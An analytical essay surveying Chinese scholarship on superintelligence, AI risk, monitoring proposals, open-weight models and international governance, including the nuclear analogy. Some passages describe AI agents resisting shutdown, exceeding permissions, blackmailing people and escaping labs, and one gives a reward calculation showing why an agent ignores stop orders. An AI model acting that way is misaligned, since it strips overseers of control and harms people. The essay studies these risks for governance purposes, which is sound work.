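It is harder to show that AI differs philosophically from earlier tools. Yang Qingfeng concedes that today's AI has no real memory, only stored and encoded information, and that its "experience" begins as human data. But he thinks machines that learn from their surroundings, perhaps including other species, could acquire knowledge that doesn't come from any human body or experience. People might then be unable to check that knowledge against their own.

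For the third break, Yang Qingfeng adapts a term from the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who says an invention brings an "upgrade of being" when it opens up a new way of life. Yang thinks "upgrade" is too mild for superintelligence and proposes a "leap of being", after Kierkegaard's leap of faith. He says people trust today's AI conditionally but might have to trust a superintelligence as Abraham trusted God. He writes that the result could be the extinction of human life and a "reset" of civilisation, like restarting a computer.

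RT-2 and later agents support the first of these breaks, but the third is a guess about something nobody has built. Yang Qingfeng himself ends by describing the article as philosophical speculation about future possibilities. He also moves too quickly from RT-2's new abilities to machine consciousness. Choosing a makeshift hammer requires planning, but it doesn't show that the robot experiences anything.

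A July 2026 discussion note from ShanghaiTech University, *从 AGI 到 ASI* ("From AGI to ASI"), seems to contradict Yang Qingfeng. Drawing on research by DeepMind, it says superintelligence will probably come through a series of AI-driven advances and continuing social change, without a single sudden "intelligence explosion". But Yang likens the technological break to bubbles bursting in boiling water, and since water also boils when heated slowly, the break he describes may be compatible with gradual progress.

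### What Yang Qingfeng concludes about danger

Wu Jing and Dong Yize (2026) argue in *超级智能是AI领域的新"话术"吗* ("Is Superintelligence Just Another Buzzword in AI?") that superintelligence is a rhetorical tactic for attracting investment, stoking anxiety and controlling public debate. Yang Qingfeng, writing in the same issue, accepts in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas", 2026) that the hype can do harm, but says that dwelling on it leads people to overlook what superintelligence could mean for human existence. He also thinks such a system might solve problems that people cannot.

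Yang Qingfeng led a Fudan report, released at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, that is more practical than his article. In it, he and his colleagues call the tool view short-sighted and somewhat harmful because it leads people to miss dangers that appear only when AI becomes very powerful. They distinguish "empirical" risks, such as misinformation, misuse and deception by AI, from "ontological" risks (存在论风险), which change how people live and what they are. An ontological risk is not necessarily existential, because a technology could transform human life without ending it.

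The Fudan team's main example involves a chatbot rather than a superintelligence. A 36-year-old American became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini in August 2025 and killed himself two months later, and his father has sued Google. The team draws on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who holds that people become who they are inside shared spaces, from the "bubble" of a couple to the "globe" of a nation. They argue that the chatbot replaced a human partner in such a bubble and gradually changed how the man thought and felt. They call this "spherical risk" because the danger grows inside a relationship rather than coming from outside it.

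The example supports only part of their case. It shows that AI can do more than give wrong answers, and that counting a model's faults may miss serious harm. But they describe the chatbot as an algorithm without consciousness or responsibility, so a supporter of the tool view could accept everything they say about the chatbot and still call it a dangerous product.

They expect attempts to contain a superintelligence to fail. If people put such a system in a cage, the authors write, they will soon find the cage open or that the cage has become the superintelligence. They prefer their "intelligent contract", which both sides could keep revising, although they admit that a superintelligence might reinterpret every line.

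Their technical proposal for making this contract work has two parts. The first monitors the AI for "moral friction" by measuring how badly it predicts each new piece of text and subtracting the error of a reference model:

*F* = Σ (*L*<sub>current</sub> − *L*<sub>reference</sub>)

Here *L* is the prediction error on each piece, and the system adds up the differences. If the total *F* passes a limit that people have set, the AI must stop and a second program examines the conflict. Suppose one rule requires a robot to break down a door to save someone, and another forbids damage to property. Ordinary logic can't handle an action that is both required and forbidden, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. The second program therefore marks the action "both" and writes an explanation for the committee that decides, which is made up of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members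 of the public.

The pause is sensible, but the alarm measures surprise more than moral difficulty. It might go off for a harmless poem in an unusual style and miss a familiar kind of fraud.

A deeper problem is that the authors promise people the final decision, but also say that a superintelligence should have a vote on changes to the contract equal to that of a person who has refused all AI enhancement. They reason that an unequal contract is only a command, and that people would be too weak to enforce commands against a superintelligence. But then people would also be too weak to enforce the contract. In his article, Yang Qingfeng hopes that both sides will benefit enough to keep the contract, since he sees no essential reason for them to harm each other.

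His view is therefore closer to Zeng Yi's than to that of the scholars who want to manage AI with existing laws and standards. He takes extinction seriously and thinks ordinary controls will not contain a superintelligence, but he seeks safety in a relationship with the machine and does not ask anyone to stop building it. One endorsement of his June 2026 book on superintelligence, which his Fudan research centre published online, warns that every response strategy has shortcomings and may prove ineffective.

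### Does a dangerous machine need a mind?

Much of this dispute is about consciousness. The Fudan team writes in its glossary that the newer definition of superintelligence stresses self-awareness and first-person experience, and Zeng also assumes that a superintelligence may be self-aware. If they are right that superintelligence requires consciousness, evidence that machines lack it is reassuring.

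Hu Yuwei and Gong Xinqi (2026), in *从语言出发* ("Starting from Language"), argue that AI built on language lacks subjective experience, motivation of its own and the ability to judge values. Liu Wei, Long Qingtian and Ma Nan (2026), in *人机环智能边界下的超级智能* ("Superintelligence within the Boundaries of Human-Machine-Environment Intelligence"), say language models struggle to reach general intelligence because they cannot refer to themselves. They recommend building "self-models" and letting machines interact with the physical world. That might make AI more capable, but a system with a model of itself could also predict the consequences of being switched off.

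Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity specialist at Guangzhou University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, thinks AI can be dangerous without being conscious. Guangming Online reported his talk of 20 November 2026 in *如何给智能体划边界?* ("How Do We Set Boundaries for AI Agents?"). He said there is no evidence that AI has self-awareness or feelings, but that an agent that can plan and revise its goals may give its task more weight than the limits on its behaviour. It will then treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get around it.

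A hypothetical calculation shows why. Suppose training has taught an agent to act as if finishing a task were worth 10 points and ignoring an order to stop carried a penalty of 3. It gets nothing if it obeys and 7 points if it carries on, so it carries on. It would obey only if the penalty were more than 10, or more than 20 if it expected people to notice its disobedience only half the time. The agent can make this choice just by comparing the results of its actions, without fearing death or disliking people.

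Fang calls this "derivative security" (衍生安全), meaning harm that arises when an autonomous agent does things nobody wanted or authorised, even though the technology has no defect. He cites experiments in which AI agents exceeded their permissions or blackmailed people.

He traces the cause to training. Older methods use a loss function, which penalises a model for departing from a standard, and he thinks this keeps the process under control. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function, which can teach a system to get results by any method that works. He overstates the contrast, since a reward can score each step and a loss can measure only the final answer. But he is right that a system has more room to find unwanted shortcuts when its trainers reward only the outcome.

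Fang shows that "AI cannot work against us" does not follow from "AI has no mind", because a statistical system can make plans that include avoiding being shut down. The January commentary in China Daily that dismissed "AI doomers" relied on this inference. Yang Jianlei doesn't state it as plainly, but his claim that fear of AI is only a misunderstanding depends on a similar one.

Most of Yang Jianlei's other claims are compatible with Fang's argument. AI may still be a product of human labour without life, values or moral responsibility, and Fang agrees that nobody has found a conscious AI. The case for holding people responsible becomes stronger, because developers choose the rewards and companies decide what an agent may do. Fang's argument doesn't show that superintelligence is near, so Yang Jianlei could still be right that China should spend its money on practical uses.

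Fang would let AI plan but not rewrite its ultimate goal, improve itself but not approve its own upgrades, use resources but not build a self-sustaining cycle of expansion, and call on other software but not widen its own permissions. The limit on upgrades matches Xue Lan's worry about AI that improves itself without human engineers. The limit on goals would not stop an agent from resisting shutdown to finish its assigned task, because the agent could do so without changing its ultimate goal.

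## AI safety as a global public good and a shared future

Fang's limits on AI agents would protect people only if developers in every country adopted them. Many Chinese international-relations scholars begin with this problem. They reason that governments need common rules because AI can do harm across borders, and no government can keep that harm out by regulating only its own companies. They often add that the rules will be fair and effective only if every country helps to write them, so they favor working through the United Nations and giving aid to countries that cannot yet test or regulate AI.

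The scholars use the economics of public goods to argue for common rules, and the official Chinese idea of a shared future to argue for who should write them. A reader can accept the first argument without accepting the second.

### What makes safety a public good

A good is *rivalrous* if one person's use leaves less for others, and *excludable* if somebody can stop others from using it. Oil is both. Fish in the open ocean are rivalrous, but it is hard to stop anyone from catching them. An academic journal is excludable but not rivalrous, since the publisher can refuse access to those who don't pay, but any number of people can read it. A stable climate is neither rivalrous nor excludable, which makes it a public good, and a global one because its benefits cross borders.

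A low risk of AI catastrophe also fits the definition of a global public good. If laboratories everywhere became safer, a farmer in Bolivia would benefit without leaving less safety for anyone in Poland, and nobody could withhold the protection from either of them. Because the benefit is shared this way, countries are likely to provide too little safety. A country with a twentieth of the world's people pays the full cost of making its own laboratories safe but gets only about a twentieth of the benefit. It may prefer to spend less and rely on others, which economists call free riding.

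*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI safety from the resources and methods needed to provide it. The team is mostly Western but includes Zhao Jing of Tsinghua and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Computing power, research money and skilled staff are all rivalrous and excludable, and a company can patent a testing method or keep it secret. Calling safety a public good therefore doesn't make the means of achieving it available to everyone.

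They also describe three ways countries' contributions can combine. With *aggregate effort*, the total counts, as it did when countries cut the gases that damage the ozone layer. With a *weakest link*, the least careful contributor matters most, as in disease control, where an outbreak can start anywhere and spread. With a *best shot*, one success is enough. If a laboratory found a reliable way to prove that an AI system was safe, others could copy it.

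An example with invented figures shows how total effort and the weakest contributor both matter for AI safety. Suppose five developers can build frontier models, each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and one developer's accident has no connection with another's. Each developer has a 0.98 probability of getting through the year safely, so the probability that all five do is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904. That leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe.

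| Developers that cut their yearly risk from 2% to 0.1% | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| One | 7.9% |
| Four | 2.4% |
| All five | 0.5% |

After four developers have reformed, the fifth accounts for most of the remaining danger. Over thirty years, a constant yearly chance of 2.4% would add up to slightly more than half. This is the situation Xue Lan described to Sanders, in which one unsafe country endangers all the others.

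But each developer's reform here lowers the risk by a little under two percentage points whatever the others do, and the caution of four developers removes three quarters of the danger. This differs from a pure weakest-link problem such as a sea wall, where one low section lets the water in however high the others are. A country therefore has good reason to make its own laboratories safer before any treaty exists.

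Real developers are also less independent than the invented ones. They copy one another's methods, so a single hidden flaw could affect all five. A developer that sees its competitors slow down for safety may be tempted to overtake them.

### From AI safety to AI itself

Chinese scholars were describing AI safety as a global public good before the phrase appeared in the best-known international statement. In July 2024, a group including Jia and Zhao released the working report *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the report treated the ability to govern AI as the shared resource, because countries can learn from one another's rules without using them up. It discussed safety alongside reliability and fairness.

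Two months later, the IDAIS statement from Venice, whose signatories included Xue Lan and Fu Ying, gave the phrase a narrower and more alarming basis. It said that loss of control or malicious use of very advanced AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that nobody had yet developed the science to prevent this. Because these risks were global, it was "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". The statement also said that states should keep safety research separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

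Chinese officials have since used similar language about AI technology itself, rather than AI safety. Premier Li Qiang told the Shanghai conference in July 2025 that AI should be an international public good, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event. He also said that people should always control AI.

The July 2026 Fudan report on governance trends by Yao Xu's team mostly follows this later usage. It lists China's contributions to AI as an international public good, including UN resolutions, open models, training courses and a weather-warning system called Mazu, which seven countries had installed by April 2026. The list also includes Tencent's plan to spend more than $150 million on cloud infrastructure in Saudi Arabia. In the economists' sense, a weather warning is close to a public good but a commercial data centre is not, because it can serve only so many customers and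 its owner can cut any of them off.

Part of the difference is linguistic. The Chinese term 公共产品 (*gonggong chanpin*) literally means "public product", and these authors apply it broadly to things a country provides for the benefit of others. In *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* ("The Three Global Initiatives and a New Approach to Global AI Governance"), Zhang Dongdong (2024) even describes China's official initiatives on development, security and civilisation as international public goods. The label makes some sense because any country may adopt a doctrine, but adopting one doesn't make a laboratory safer.

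### What a shared future adds

The economics explains why countries might provide too little safety, but not who should make the rules. The idea of a community with a shared future for mankind answers that question. The foreign ministry's text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says that AI governance affects the fate of all humanity, so countries should consult one another, build the system together and share its benefits, while respecting one another's sovereignty.

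Scholars have developed this official language into longer arguments. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("China's Plan and Strategic Practice for Advancing Global AI Safety Governance"), start from the official view that security should be common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable. They use these four ideas to explain the aims, tasks, methods and driving force of AI safety governance, and link them to a "digital community with a shared future". Their account of China's actions includes expanding the supply of AI safety public goods, but begins with speeding up China's own AI development.

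Zhang Dongdong contrasts China's approach with a Western one that he says puts Western countries' own development first, seeks absolute security and expects civilisations to clash. The example of the invented developers partly supports his point about security, because no country in it could make itself completely safe alone. But his description of the West is too sweeping, since Western scientists also signed the Venice statement, which calls for joint emergency plans and mutual recognition of safety rules.

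The Fudan report makes the most detailed case. It calls for equal participation, arguing that a few countries now write rules that many others have to live with. It cites the G7's Hiroshima process and the Global Partnership on AI, both run mainly by rich countries, as examples. It favors the UN as the main channel because the UN represents everyone. At its 78th session, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on building AI capacity, with 143 countries as sponsors or co-signatories.

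Their argument for capacity building rests on a long account of inequality. North America, Europe and Asia had 484 of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers in November 2025. The price of using a chatbot can also depend on the user's language. Companies usually charge by the *token*, a fragment of text, and most systems divide English efficiently but may need several times as many tokens to express the same meaning in Thai, Swahili or Amharic. An Ethiopian firm could therefore pay several times as much as a British one. On safety, Yao has proposed tools and training elsewhere, and the authors would add shared warnings about threats.

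Finally, these scholars oppose exclusive clubs of countries. They say Chinese projects should be open to every willing country and should not require partners to break with a rival camp. They also say China should not make technical aid conditional on any particular system of regulation.

That last principle fits badly with the worry about weak links. If one careless developer can endanger everyone, the obvious precaution is to demand safety measures before helping anyone build more powerful AI. The Venice signatories suggested that states might similarly make access to their markets depend on meeting common standards. The Fudan authors answer that conditions tend to create new forms of dependence, and that countries have a right to regulate AI in keeping with their own laws and traditions. Their argument is a reasonable defence of differences over privacy or employment, but it is much weaker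 when a model might help someone attack another country's power grid.

Blomquist and colleagues raise the related worry that calling safety everyone's responsibility may place too little of it on the leading developers and their governments. Climate negotiators dealt with this through "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but those that contributed most to the problem have more. Applied to frontier AI, the principle would put most of the burden on the United States and China. The Fudan scholars' account of China's role calls for infrastructure, open models, training, work on autonomous weapons and shared threat information, but proposes no limits on Chinese frontier developers.

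Shared danger doesn't always lead countries to cooperate. Qi Haotian sorts countries' relations over AI into four types: joint regulation and prevention, coordinated development, competitive confrontation, and cautious isolation. He expects the type to vary with the risk, so governments may work together to keep AI from causing a nuclear crisis while still racing each other to build language models.

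### Catastrophe and the development gap

The Venice statement's case depends almost entirely on the risk of catastrophe. Most of the Fudan report would stand without that risk, because a country needs computing power, data in its own languages and a voice at the UN even if AI can never escape control. Only the red lines and some of the emergency measures would lose their purpose.

Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, the report's English edition, call security risks "a bottom-line issue" but say that capacity building, inclusive development and access to technology are becoming more prominent. They give four reasons for cooperation between rich and poor countries, listing development first and security third. Under security, they discuss discrimination, data leaks, deepfakes, cyberattacks and an arms race, but not loss of control. Zhang Dongdong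 likewise lists a shortage of development before a shortage of security.

A November 2026 article on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, gives catastrophe somewhat more weight. It is an official commentary, not a scholar's paper. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?") discusses forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and electricity systems, and military misjudgement. It then raises a possibility it presents as more alarming still, that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. It immediately concludes that no country can manage such risks alone, though the attacks on water systems would support that conclusion just as well. The next paragraph moves to the development gap, citing World Bank figures that 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital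 are in a few developed countries.

The order of a list is weak evidence of what the Fudan team fears most. Someone mainly worried about extinction might still begin a speech to African and South-East Asian ministers by discussing computing power and local languages. The team also spends a whole chapter on AI's dangers, including sudden loss of control. It has a good reason for linking safety with development, since a government can't take part in a testing system if it has nobody who can run the tests.

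The Fudan scholars add that safety science could be the "greatest common denominator" among countries that disagree about much else. This would include shared testing methods, risk categories and systems for reporting accidents, which they hope will become public goods in their own right. Engineers from rival states can compare tests without settling who should lead the world. The Fudan scholars leave open how a coalition that countries joined to get more AI would behave if safety required them to accept less of it.

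### Open models as a public good or a shared danger

Chinese writers disagree more about what sharing AI with poorer countries should include than about whether to share it. The hardest case is the *open-weight* model, whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. Copying the weights costs almost nothing and nobody can take them back, so such a model is closer to a textbook public good than most of the projects in the Fudan report.

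Yao and colleagues describe open models as the core of what China offers the world in AI. By February 2026, Alibaba had released more than 400 models in its Qwen series. Users had downloaded them over a billion times from the sharing site Hugging Face and made more than 200,000 modified versions. A Ugandan team built one of these, Sunflower, which covers 31 of the country's languages. An American or Chinese company that sold access only through its own servers might never have considered those languages worth supporting. Singapore's national AI programme replaced Meta's Llama with Qwen as the basis for a model of South-East Asian languages, partly because small businesses can run the Qwen-based version on ordinary computers.

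The same features can spread danger. In their chapter on risk, the authors warn that if capabilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview became public, attackers could use the software flaws it finds to paralyse critical infrastructure very quickly. They also note that in 2022 researchers altered a medical AI system and had it generate 40,000 potential chemical weapons within hours. Open weights make this kind of alteration much easier, and the victims may never have used the model. The authors praise open release in one chapter and fear public access in another, but they do not say how capable a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private.

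The conflict is sharper in the Venice statement, whose signatories wanted developers to monitor highly capable models after release and to shut a model down safely if someone used it outside the conditions for which it had been tested. Developers can do neither when a copy is running on someone else's computer, so Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed requirements that the most capable open models could hardly meet. Chinese scholars are still discussing the question. Xue spoke at a 2026 safety forum in Shanghai whose topics included open weights, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

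The Fudan authors' main reply is that closed models are dangerous too. A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on one foreign company's system may find it too expensive to switch, and that company can raise its prices or withdraw the service. They also complain that developers did not publish the training code for over nine in ten leading models in 2025. The criticism is fair, but releasing a model's weights doesn't reveal its training code either.

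These scholars prefer strict rules for a few grave dangers and flexible rules elsewhere, which suggests a compromise. Developers could publish ordinary models and restrict those that pass a threshold of dangerous ability. But one general-purpose model may both translate Luganda and find flaws in banking software. Someone would have to test for the dangerous ability before release, and a mistaken release could not be undone.

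Safety research has a milder version of this problem, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Countries can share accident-reporting procedures and shutdown mechanisms without making anyone's AI much more powerful. But work that makes a model more reliable or explains how it reasons may also make it more capable. Governments may therefore hold back some of the research that would protect everyone, and companies may describe ordinary improvements as safety work.

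### Whether a universal forum can act in time

The UN moves slowly. Its members agreed in September 2024 to create an independent scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, but the dialogue did not meet until July 2026, in Geneva. The Fudan authors expect a fuller scientific report and another meeting, in New York, in 2027. They cite an estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, the length of those tasks would have grown almost ninefold between the agreement and the first meeting.

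Rules that bind countries take longer still. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and had produced no binding agreement by the time the Fudan report appeared. The report attributes this to the consensus requirement, which lets a few countries block an agreement.

These scholars accept that the UN lacks money and struggles to carry out decisions and coordinate great powers. They would use it as a meeting place and a source of help for poorer countries, with smaller groups such as BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the G20 acting as an "agile supplement". China and the South-East Asian countries of ASEAN, for instance, have agreed to work towards an AI safety network that would assess algorithms, warn of risky models and coordinate emergency responses.

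This looks somewhat like the clubs the authors oppose. They respond that exclusion makes a club harmful, and that a small group can try out rules that others later adopt. But neither BRICS nor the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation includes the United States. If an American laboratory lost control of a model, countries relying on a warning system without US participation might learn of it too late. The G20 includes both China and the United States, though the Fudan authors discuss it mainly in connection with African development.

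A direct channel between Beijing and Washington would probably be the quickest useful one in an emergency involving frontier AI, and the authors recommend continuing the two governments' official talks on AI. Public-goods theory supports these talks. A *privileged group* is a set of countries with enough resources, and enough at stake, to provide a public good even if nobody else contributes. China and the United States could qualify, because each would gain a great deal from preventing a catastrophe that began in the other. But other countries would get their equal voice only after these two governments had made the most urgent decisions.

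The Fudan scholars would reduce that burden by lowering expectations. They think a single high-standard global system is not achievable for now, so they would start with mutual restraint on disinformation, cyberattacks and the misuse of models. They also suggest compatible data formats and testing tools, which might lead to larger agreements, and unofficial talks among scholars when governments are not speaking. None of these steps requires every country to agree first. The steps would do more against criminals who misuse AI than against a sudden loss of control. For that, the scholars propose red lines but no body able to enforce them within days.

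China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Fudan report presents as a public platform aimed especially at the developing world. A Tsinghua CISS podcast discusses whether Americans see the organization as a geopolitical instrument or a multilateral public good. It could be both, as Dong Ting implied when she listed "global public good" among the strategic framings of AI risk. Outsiders could judge the organization partly by whether it tested Chinese frontier models as strictly as foreign ones and published the results for both members and non-members.

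## Whether AI risk resembles nuclear risk

People who want an international body to test AI models often have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind. Its inspectors check that countries don't secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. António Guterres called for an AI equivalent when he addressed the UN Security Council in July 2023, and many scholars make similar comparisons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 academic works that draw explicitly on nuclear history for lessons about the early governance of a powerful technology, security between states, international agreements and domestic safety rules.

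Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, who teach international and public affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, think the comparison is mostly misleading. They don't deny that AI can do serious harm, but they fear that rules designed for nuclear technology would miss the real dangers. They also fear that such rules would restrict access to AI, which would slow innovation and leave poorer countries further behind.

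Su and Jia are answering people such as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, who wants governments to control AI research much as they control nuclear technology. They also cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who argued in an October 2023 article that the history of nuclear arms control could help prevent an AI arms race. Su and Jia say Guterres took up this idea, although he spoke three months before the article appeared.

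### The "disruptive technology" error

The first error Su and Jia discuss is grouping AI with nuclear technology because both are "disruptive". They trace it to a theory in international relations that a country rises when it masters the leading technology of its time before its rivals do, as Britain did with steam-powered textile mills and Germany with the chemical industry. On this theory, nuclear technology was the leading technology of its time and AI is today's, so governments should expect similar races and dangers.

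Su and Jia reply that a technology's spread through an economy matters as much as its invention. Electricity, for example, took about 50 years to raise productivity. They think AI spreads very differently from nuclear technology, and borrow a contrast from Denis Hayes, the American environmentalist who organised the first Earth Day in 1970. Hayes argued that nuclear power needs a strong central authority because its uncontrolled spread would do irreparable harm, while loosely organised groups can manage solar power. Su and Jia liken AI to solar power because AI depends on open research and nobody can list its uses in advance.

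Su and Jia also think regulators lack different kinds of knowledge about the two technologies. With nuclear technology, the problem is "information asymmetry" (信息不对称). An inspector knows what a bomb does and what goes into it, but may not know where a government has hidden its uranium. With AI, the problem is "shared ignorance" (共同无知), because neither the regulator nor the developer can predict what will go wrong or where. Rival nuclear powers also knew what they had to prevent, so they could compete and still work together to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Su and Jia see no such agreement on what, at a minimum, countries must prevent with AI.

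They argue that people group AI and nuclear technology together because each stands out from other technologies of its era, but that this does not make the two alike. The comparison makes AI look like a matter of national survival, which pushes research into secrecy and strengthens the case against open models. It may also draw so much money into AI that a country misses the next important technology. Few people before 2022 foresaw how important AI would become, so governments have little reason to trust their own predictions about what comes after it.

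Su and Jia would regulate the components that allow AI to spread, rather than its finished forms and functions. This is closer to the nuclear model than they acknowledge, since nuclear inspectors also concentrate on ingredients, such as uranium. The nearest equivalent in frontier AI is the advanced chip. Su and Jia say that AI has a fairly low technical threshold, which is true of downloading a model but not of training one of the most capable. They observe that computing power became a bottleneck only with the rise of large language models. This partly supports their position, because a bottleneck that appeared unexpectedly could also disappear.

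### The Cold War error

The other error is to treat the relationship between China and the United States as a repeat of the one between the Soviet Union and the United States. The Cold War powers led blocs that hardly traded with each other, and each power usually saw the other's gain as its own loss. Su and Jia say that China and the United States depend on each other economically and that other countries have much more influence than they did during the Cold War. Cai calls the relationship "symbiotic competition" (共生性竞争), partly because supply chains are connected and scientists work across borders.

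Su and Jia suggest two reasons why the Cold War comparison is popular. Many international-relations scholars who write about AI used to study nuclear weapons and turn to what they know. Others choose it for political gain, and Su and Jia accuse American hawks of using it to win support for a harder line on China. They regard the American export rule of January 2025, which tried to deny China advanced chips, model weights and cloud computing, as Cold War arms control applied to the wrong technology. They argue that such a blockade cannot work when a company like DeepSeek publishes its models. Withholding American weights does achieve little when an open Chinese model is available, but withholding chips may still have an effect.

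They make a better point about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire the bomb. If governments expect an AI treaty to divide countries in the same way, those that are behind have a reason to build as much as they can before it takes effect, so proposing the treaty could speed up the race.

They also note that it took frightening events such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to make governments control nuclear risks, and that AI had produced nothing similar. AI has since had a serious incident. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The hack made calls for common safety standards more urgent, but it did not bring two governments close to war.

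The nuclear model has also weakened. In *What is nuclear order?*, Jiang Tianjiao (2026) of Fudan University writes that the order in which Washington and Moscow set nuclear rules for the world has irreversibly ended and that nothing has yet replaced it. Jiang attributes this partly to the rise of China, India and other powers. A treaty system designed for two dominant countries would therefore be a strange model now, even for nuclear weapons.

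These differences don't rule out every nuclear precedent, because governments can adopt a useful procedure even if their relationship is unlike the one that produced it. India and Pakistan, for example, have a military hotline and exchange lists of their nuclear sites each year, although neither is a superpower and their rivalry is not much like the Cold War.

### Several comparisons instead of one

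Su and Jia would replace the nuclear analogy with several others, each for a different feature of AI. Like the internet and biotechnology, AI has no single centre. Like electricity (a comparison they take from Fu Ying of Tsinghua) and the steam engine, it has uses almost everywhere. It also resembles the sweetener aspartame and the plastic polyethylene, because it goes into many other products. They suggest food safety as an analogy for regulation, because many different standards operate there at once. They think using several analogies will remind people that no earlier technology is a complete guide to AI.

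They want experts to explain AI's risks to the public more calmly, to separate near-term dangers from distant ones, and to stop superintelligence and doomsday from dominating the discussion. They also want governments to make decisions openly and involve companies, researchers and other countries. Su and Jia expect AI governance to remain a "regime complex" (机制复合体), meaning overlapping rules and institutions with no single authority. It would include risk audits, classification by level of danger, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision.

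This is sensible for most uses of AI, but it helps less with catastrophic risk. Aspartame is a good comparison for a model built into many office programs, but not for an agent that resists being switched off. Su and Jia also recommend comparisons partly because they don't cause panic. They criticise the hawks for something similar, choosing historical examples for their effect on an audience.

Their claim that nobody can predict what AI will do supports their call for calm less than they think, because it also means nobody can be confident that the fears are exaggerated. They cite research which found that expert warnings, not real disasters, created public fear of AI, but warnings about something that has never happened have to come from people who have studied it.

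### Nuclear weapons and frontier AI compared

Su and Jia compare nuclear technology with AI in general, and most AI could never cause a catastrophe. The comparison looks somewhat different when it covers only nuclear weapons and frontier AI.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What can inspectors count? | Warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips and large data centres, but not ideas or hidden copies of a model |
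| Who holds it? | Nine governments | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
| How easy is it to copy? | Very hard, because every weapon needs scarce material | Training a model is expensive, but copying a finished one costs almost nothing |
| Does harm need a decision to use it? | Usually, apart from accidents | Yes for deliberate misuse, no for loss of control |
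| How could others check compliance? | Inspections, satellite images and records of material | No established method, though outsiders could monitor chips and test models |

Frontier AI looks most like nuclear technology before training is complete, when a developer still needs a lot of equipment that is hard to hide. After someone publishes or steals the weights, it looks much more like the technology Su and Jia describe.

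Who decides to cause harm matters more than their article suggests. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening the people who might order an attack, so it cannot deter a malfunction. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes how an AI system might issue a false warning or carry out a cyberattack that nobody ordered. The other government could take this for deliberate hostility and retaliate before learning the truth. The closest nuclear equivalent is a false alarm, which is one reason nuclear powers want a reliable way to talk to each other.

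### The case for learning from nuclear history

The Soviet Union and the United States deeply distrusted each other but still agreed to limit their weapons and stay in contact during crises. Their example counters the claim that China and the United States must trust each other before they can cooperate on AI. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that people must keep control over nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS calls this a red line in the center's June 2026 report and would ask Britain, France and Russia to accept it too. The agreement is still only a shared principle, and he acknowledges that verification problems and a lack of trust stand in the way of anything more detailed.

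Chinese scholars have been discussing arms control as a possible model for governing AI for some time. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues (2023), in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("AI's International Security Challenges and Their Governance"), listed it among several competing proposals for military AI and predicted that none would prevail in the short term. Since then, the nuclear-risk measure that Chinese scholars have borrowed most often is the hotline.

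Dong Ting explains the value of the US-Soviet hotline in her chapter of the June report. During the Cuban missile crisis, diplomatic messages took hours to arrive, and the Americans needed almost twelve hours to decode one important letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up the hotline in June 1963. They first used it formally during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, and again during the wars of 1971 and 1973. Dong says it repeatedly gave leaders a few hours in which they did not have to react, though it settled none of the Cold War's basic conflicts. Her proposal for a pause to consult about suspicious AI-generated videos follows this example.

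The idea of a hotline is consistent with her contrast between measurable nuclear risk and disputed AI risk, because one is useful even, and perhaps especially, when the two sides disagree about what the danger is.

In the same report, Qi Haotian of Peking University cites US-Soviet hotlines and arms control agreements as precedents for a channel on military AI, but wants its task to be narrow. Officials would use it to find out whether a dangerous anomaly was real, whether it was still spreading and whether someone had faked it, and would leave blame for later. A short standard message would give the time of the event, the sector affected, signs of possible deception, the steps taken to contain it and how confident the sender was about who had caused it.

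The same message would also work for a civilian accident. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory and begins to interfere with an American electricity company. Beijing could tell Washington when the agent escaped, which systems it had reached and how engineers were trying to stop it, without handing over the model or admitting legal responsibility. The Americans would then have less reason to treat the interference as an attack. The channel would not stop the agent, and it would be useless if the laboratory had not noticed the escape.

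Sun told Lim and Kok that for such a system to work, the two countries must recognise shared vulnerabilities but need not trust each other first. Xiao, his colleague at CISS, suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. She points out that companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. She also proposes voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyberattacks and of infrastructure that both countries would protect from them.

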